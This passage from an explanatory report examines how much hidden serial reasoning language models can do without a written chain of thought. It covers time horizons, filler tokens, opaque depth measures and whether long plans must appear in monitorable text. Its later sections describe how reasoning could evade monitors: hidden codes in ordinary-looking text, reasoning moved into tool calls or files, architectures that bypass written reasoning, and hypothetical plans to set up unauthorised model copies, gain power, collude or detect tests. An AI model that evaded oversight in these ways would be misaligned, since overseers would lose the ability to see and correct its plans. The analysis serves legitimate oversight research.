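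METR's original study found a doubling time of 182 days for agents that can reason in writing while they work on software tasks. Ward and colleagues attribute the difference to longer written reasoning, which has produced most gains since GPT-4, when the two trends diverge, but doesn't help a model that has to answer at once. The choice of subject explains less, because even their fastest subject area had a doubling time of 246 days. The difference is uncertain, though, because 182 days lies within their interval of 167 to 691 days.

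### GPT-6 Astra on the same tests

The trend pointed to about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has probably already passed 7 minutes. A follow-up to the study, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, reports Astra's results on 37 of the benchmarks. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, compared with four for GPT-5.5.

With so many near-perfect scores, the usual fit works poorly. It gives a horizon of 2.5 hours, but the curve is so shallow that it puts Astra's success at 80% for one-minute tasks and, when extended, at 33% for tasks that take a person 32 hours, which is hard to believe. The follow-up therefore adds ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumes Astra would fail all of them. This lowers the horizon to about 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks on which Astra's performance hardly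 varies lowers it to 9 minutes.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes, and notes that the UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes using only mathematics. The upper end depends on the imaginary benchmarks. With three of them instead of ten, at 4, 8 and 16 hours, the estimate rises to 43 minutes. A critic in the comments objected that nobody knows whether Astra would fail every task longer than two hours, and that the data support only a horizon "somewhere north of 8 minutes".

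A single horizon also hides large differences between tasks.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | Astra | Astra's 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3% | 15% | 15 seconds |
| Tower of London | 37% | 70% | 17 seconds |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 1.2 minutes |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.5 minutes |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% | 24 minutes |
| Detecting sabotage from an agent's actions | 56% | 54% | 2.6 hours |
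| Chains of look-ups | 63% | 100% | Too long to measure |

The horizons are shortest for the puzzles that most resemble search. In the Tower of London, a standard psychological test of planning, the solver moves balls between pegs to reach a given arrangement. Astra's horizon on this test is 17 seconds, even though it solves most of the puzzles. Its horizon of 2.6 hours for detecting sabotage probably reflects how long people take to read a record of an agent's work. A transformer reads the whole record in parallel, so its long horizon on this task isn't evidence that it plans far ahead.

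### Filler tokens and chains of facts

Astra does better on some tasks if the prompt ends with meaningless text. The researchers added the numbers from 1 to $N$ after the question and checked that Astra used no hidden reasoning tokens. Ten numbers raised its accuracy on competition mathematics by 2.1 percentage points, 100 numbers by 9.5 and 500 numbers by 12.4. Astra solved 77.1% of the problems without filler, so adding 500 numbers eliminated about half of its errors. Adding 1,000 brought no further gain. The effect was smaller on most other tasks, and on a set of numerical questions about scheming, ten filler numbers lowered accuracy by 14 points.

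Earlier models also improved with extra tokens in the prompt. On easy competition problems, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 45% to 51% when the prompt included the numbers 1 to 300, and repeating the problem several times helped by the same amount. Rows of dots and dummy Latin text worked about as well as numbers. Describing the extra tokens as a help or as a distraction made no difference, so the model was probably not just responding to encouragement.

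These results go beyond the experiments with dots in an earlier section, where small models needed special training to benefit. Filler adds no layers, but it can help with calculations that seem serial, because many have independent parts. In 47 × 36 + 58 × 29, for example, a model can compute both products in parallel before adding them. Repeating the problem may also help because the model can use information from the second half when it processes the first half again.

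Questions that combine several remembered facts leave less room for parallel work. A model asked which element has an atomic number equal to Mozart's age when he died has to recall 35 before it can look up bromine. If we ask for the year that element was discovered, the model needs a third fact, which it can look up only after the second. These lookups have to happen in successive layers, and the relevant knowledge must be available in layers late enough to use the previous result.

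Informal tests suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, can chain two or three facts in this way and Astra four or five, if at least one of the facts is somewhat obscure. Astra also made no mistakes on the look-up benchmark, which has chains of up to ten steps. But a chain of look-ups requires no choice between branches, so it measures how many steps a model can follow and doesn't test whether the model can find a path itself.

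### Why minutes do not count serial steps

People do most calculations one step at a time, so the time a person needs for a task doesn't separate the total amount of work from the length of the longest chain of dependent steps. Someone with a calculator might need an hour to add up 1,000 numbers, but a machine that adds many pairs at the same time needs only ten rounds. Conversely, a person can trace seven edges through a short list in well under a minute, but in the path-star experiments of Xu and colleagues, the longest arms that GPT-5.4 could handle better than chance had seven vertices.

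The token measure has a similar problem. o3-mini needs 1,500 forward passes to write 1,500 tokens, while GPT-5.5 answers after only one or a few, so GPT-5.5 cannot be repeating o3-mini's steps one by one. It may use a shortcut, do several steps in parallel or have memorized the answer. Some of o3-mini's tokens may also have only restated the problem or checked a result. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks include some factual recall.

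*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) looks more directly at how many steps depend on each other, comparing three open models with and without a chain of thought. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with two to eight steps, Qwen 2.5-32B's accuracy rose from 40% to 94% when it could reason in writing. On MMLU, which mainly tests knowledge, it rose only from 82% to 84%. Accuracy fell steadily as problems required more steps when the models answered without written reasoning, but hardly changed when they had it.

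Kurtulush takes this as a sign that longer problems strain the serial capacity of one pass. But GPT-5.5 solves 84% of a newer set of similar problems without a chain of thought, and Astra solves 97%. Since these models can solve such problems in one or a few passes, a lack of serial depth is probably not the main reason Qwen could not. The smaller models may not have learned to use their layers for such problems.

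### Opaque serial depth

Researchers can calculate an architecture's limit on unwritten serial computation without testing the model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a model's entire run, including all the tokens it writes, as one circuit. They mark some points as readable, such as the input and output tokens. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of operations that passes through no readable point on the way.

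The same function can have many circuits, so the definition uses the shallowest one:

$$\mathrm{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P}\ \mathrm{length}(P).$$

Here $C$ is any circuit that computes $f$, and $P$ is any path through it. The circuit's size can grow at most polynomially with the model's parameter count, which rules out a giant table of stored answers. An operation on two numbers counts as one step, and so does applying a simple function to one number.

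Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, but counting the operations in any circuit that works gives an upper limit on the shallowest circuit's depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output.

1. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a nonlinear function, which takes 2 steps.
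2. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four inputs by weights, adds the results in pairs and applies the function. This takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps.
3. The output multiplies four numbers by weights and adds the results, which takes 1 + 2 = 3 steps.

The depth is therefore at most 9. The same method gives these limits for Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum prompt lengths:

| Model | Upper limit on depth |
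|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, so its limit corresponds to about 170 operations per layer. Most of those operations only add up the numbers in a weighted sum, so these limits do not mean that the models can take thousands of reasoning steps.

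### A different way to count

Sheffield and colleagues proposed an alternative later in 2026. They allow one operation to be any function of two 32-bit numbers, which merges many small steps. For a typical layer of Gemma 3 1B, which attends to the latest 512 tokens, they count as follows:

| Part of the layer | Depth |
|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values, from 1,152 numbers each | 10 |
| Attention scores, from 256 products each | 9 |
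| Scaling and exponential function | 2 |
| Weighted average over 512 tokens | 11 |
| Combining the heads | 10 |
| Normalising and adding to the residual stream | 3 |
| Feedforward part | 28 |
| Total | 73 |

The model has 22 such layers. Another four attend to up to 32,768 tokens, which takes 6 more steps each, and choosing the next token takes 32. The total is

$$22 \times 73 + 4 \times 79 + 32 = 1954,$$

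less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' figure for the same model. Because the number depends so much on the counting rules, Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a public model's.

The more important difference is in what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the user decide, and suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from a given point in the computation, or asking what training rewarded at that point. Sheffield and colleagues set fixed conditions. The tokens must have got their meaning from training on material that people can understand, the developer must not have added new symbols or vectors to the output, and no later change may have turned the tokens into a code for another type of data. Developers can check these conditions before they train a model, but under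 them a chain of thought still counts as readable if it becomes garbled during ordinary reinforcement learning.

Under this definition, a model that feeds back 1,000 continuous thoughts has 1,000 times the depth of a single pass. A looped transformer multiplies its depth by the number of loops. Depth can also rise for reasons that have little to do with reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeatedly normalises groups of 16 numbers, which adds about 12,200 steps to its longest path. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their measure, since such a small calculation cannot contain a plan.

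By one estimate, the depth of ordinary transformers will double every three to four years if present trends continue. Horizons without a chain of thought have doubled about every year, so most of that growth must come from something other than added depth, such as more knowledge, more parallel computation or better use of the existing layers.

Astra may be a partial exception. According to press reports, it might be a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's previous models may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. Without more details, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much depth contributed to Astra's results.

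### The case of DiffusionGemma

The two definitions give different results for DiffusionGemma, a Google model that starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 steps, rather than writing tokens one after another. Between steps, it passes on the current tokens and a vector for each position. This vector is the average of the embeddings of all possible tokens, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each.

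*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) compares DiffusionGemma's depth with that of the Gemma 4 model it derives from. If nobody can read the vectors, the longest opaque chain runs through all 48 steps and has up to 608,016 operations, 28.6 times as many as in the Gemma 4 model. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, so the chain is typically about a third of that length. If the vectors are readable, each step counts separately, and the depth is only 1.1 times that of the Gemma 4 model.

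To find out which figure is right, Engels and colleagues kept only the eight most probable tokens in each vector, or only those with a probability above 3%. The model did as well as before on tests of mathematics, science and programming. Most tokens above a similar threshold were candidates for the final word at that position or a nearby one, or words close in meaning. The information passed between steps therefore seems to be mostly a readable draft of the text.

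The test is not conclusive, because the shortened vectors still contain exact probabilities, which could carry information that the words do not. Engels and colleagues add that seeing every draft does not show why the model made its changes, especially since later words can influence earlier ones. But in tests of how much a monitor can learn from the text, DiffusionGemma did about as well as Gemma 4.

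Sheffield and colleagues nevertheless assign it a high depth, because training on human text never gave the vectors themselves a meaning. Their rule doesn't take into account whether people can read a particular model's vectors today, but it does allow for further training making them opaque. Engels and colleagues also consider that likely enough to recommend repeating their tests on future models.

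### The argument that long plans must appear in text

Brown-Cohen and colleagues developed their measure to make an argument about oversight precise. Sheffield and colleagues apply it to dangerous plans, such as secretly setting up an unauthorised copy of a model inside a company. The argument has four premises:

1. In one forward pass, a model can carry out only a limited number of steps that depend on each other.
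2. Working out a long plan takes more dependent steps than that.
3. The model can return intermediate results to its first layer only by writing text.
4. People or monitoring programs can understand this text.

If all four are true, at least part of the reasoning behind a long plan must appear in a form that someone can read.

For a known architecture, the limit on dependent steps is mathematically certain. A model like Gemma 3 27B, for example, can perform fewer than about 12,000 elementary operations in sequence. But this limit doesn't determine how much planning a model can do with those operations. Astra's results suggest that new models can do much more than their predecessors with at most a few times the depth.

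The claim that results can return only as text holds for ordinary transformers if "text" includes everything the model writes. A monitor that reads only the chain of thought could therefore miss reasoning in program comments, tool calls or notes saved to a file. The claim fails for models with continuous thoughts and for models that store activations in memory and read them later. A company could thus invalidate the argument by changing the architecture, even if the new model behaved no differently at first.

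Whether people can understand a model's written reasoning is an empirical question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments in which models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor when they could solve the task only with a chain of thought. In theory, however, a transformer could hide messages in ordinary-looking text so that no monitor could detect them. Citing Astra's system card, Sheffield and colleagues also note that its chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than those of OpenAI's earlier models.

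Paraphrasing a model's reasoning is one way to look for hidden codes. If the model depends on the exact wording, it should fail when the text is reworded. Anthropic tried a version of this with Claude Mythos Preview by training a base model on its reasoning and, separately, on paraphrases of that reasoning. The two resulting models performed about equally well, which suggests that the useful content was in the meaning. The result does not rule out a code that the model rarely uses, and a paraphrase that keeps the meaning would not expose a misleading explanation.

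### Large searches in few steps

The strongest objection is to the remaining premise, that a long plan takes more dependent steps than one pass allows. A very large search can need few sequential steps. Suppose a planner considers ten options at each of six moves, which makes a million possible lines. It can evaluate them all at once and then work backwards to the best first move. Finding the best of ten options takes four rounds of pairwise comparisons, so six moves take 24 rounds. Looking one move further takes four more rounds but ten times as many evaluations.

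Gemma 3 27B's limit would leave plenty of room for those rounds, but the model lacks the capacity to run a million evaluations in parallel. The bound on serial depth offers little protection against searches of this kind. The doubling method shows that very long paths through a known graph can also be followed without many layers.

Some plans don't allow such shortcuts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of choices whose outcomes are partly random. Under widely accepted conjectures, no low-depth circuit can solve this problem in general. Sheffield and colleagues argue that someone can consider many strategies in parallel, but eventually has to develop one, notice what is wrong with it and revise it. Each revision depends on the previous one, so extra parallel computation helps less.

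Defenders of the argument can also reply that models rarely learn highly parallel search procedures, even when weights that implement them exist. The experiments with path-star graphs and Astra's short horizons on Sudoku, KenKen and the Tower of London support this reply. This evidence is a better guide to what a model can do today than a theoretical construction with billions of padding tokens.

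But the reply is unproven and describes only what training has produced so far. Small transformers learned parallel methods for finding paths when their training data covered many lengths. Between GPT-5.5 and Astra, accuracy without a chain of thought roughly doubled on chess puzzles and the Tower of London. If better training keeps producing such methods, the amount of planning that fits into one pass could grow quickly while the depth hardly changes. Measuring depth would not reveal that growth, so developers also have to test what their models can do without writing out their reasoning.

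A model may need little planning to carry out a long plan. If it learned the plan from its training data, it only has to recall and adapt it. It could also pursue a goal without working out the whole route, as Leela's network may do in long checkmates. A language model that acts over many steps can also see what each action achieved before it chooses the next.

Ward and colleagues think three minutes of hidden reasoning might be enough to decide whether to follow an instruction, or to recognise that a situation is a test. They think it is probably not enough to work out a long-term plan to gain power or collude with other copies of the model. A model that made the same short decision at every step could still act consistently over a long period. Its text might then contain no plan, so a monitor would have to recognise the pattern in its actions.
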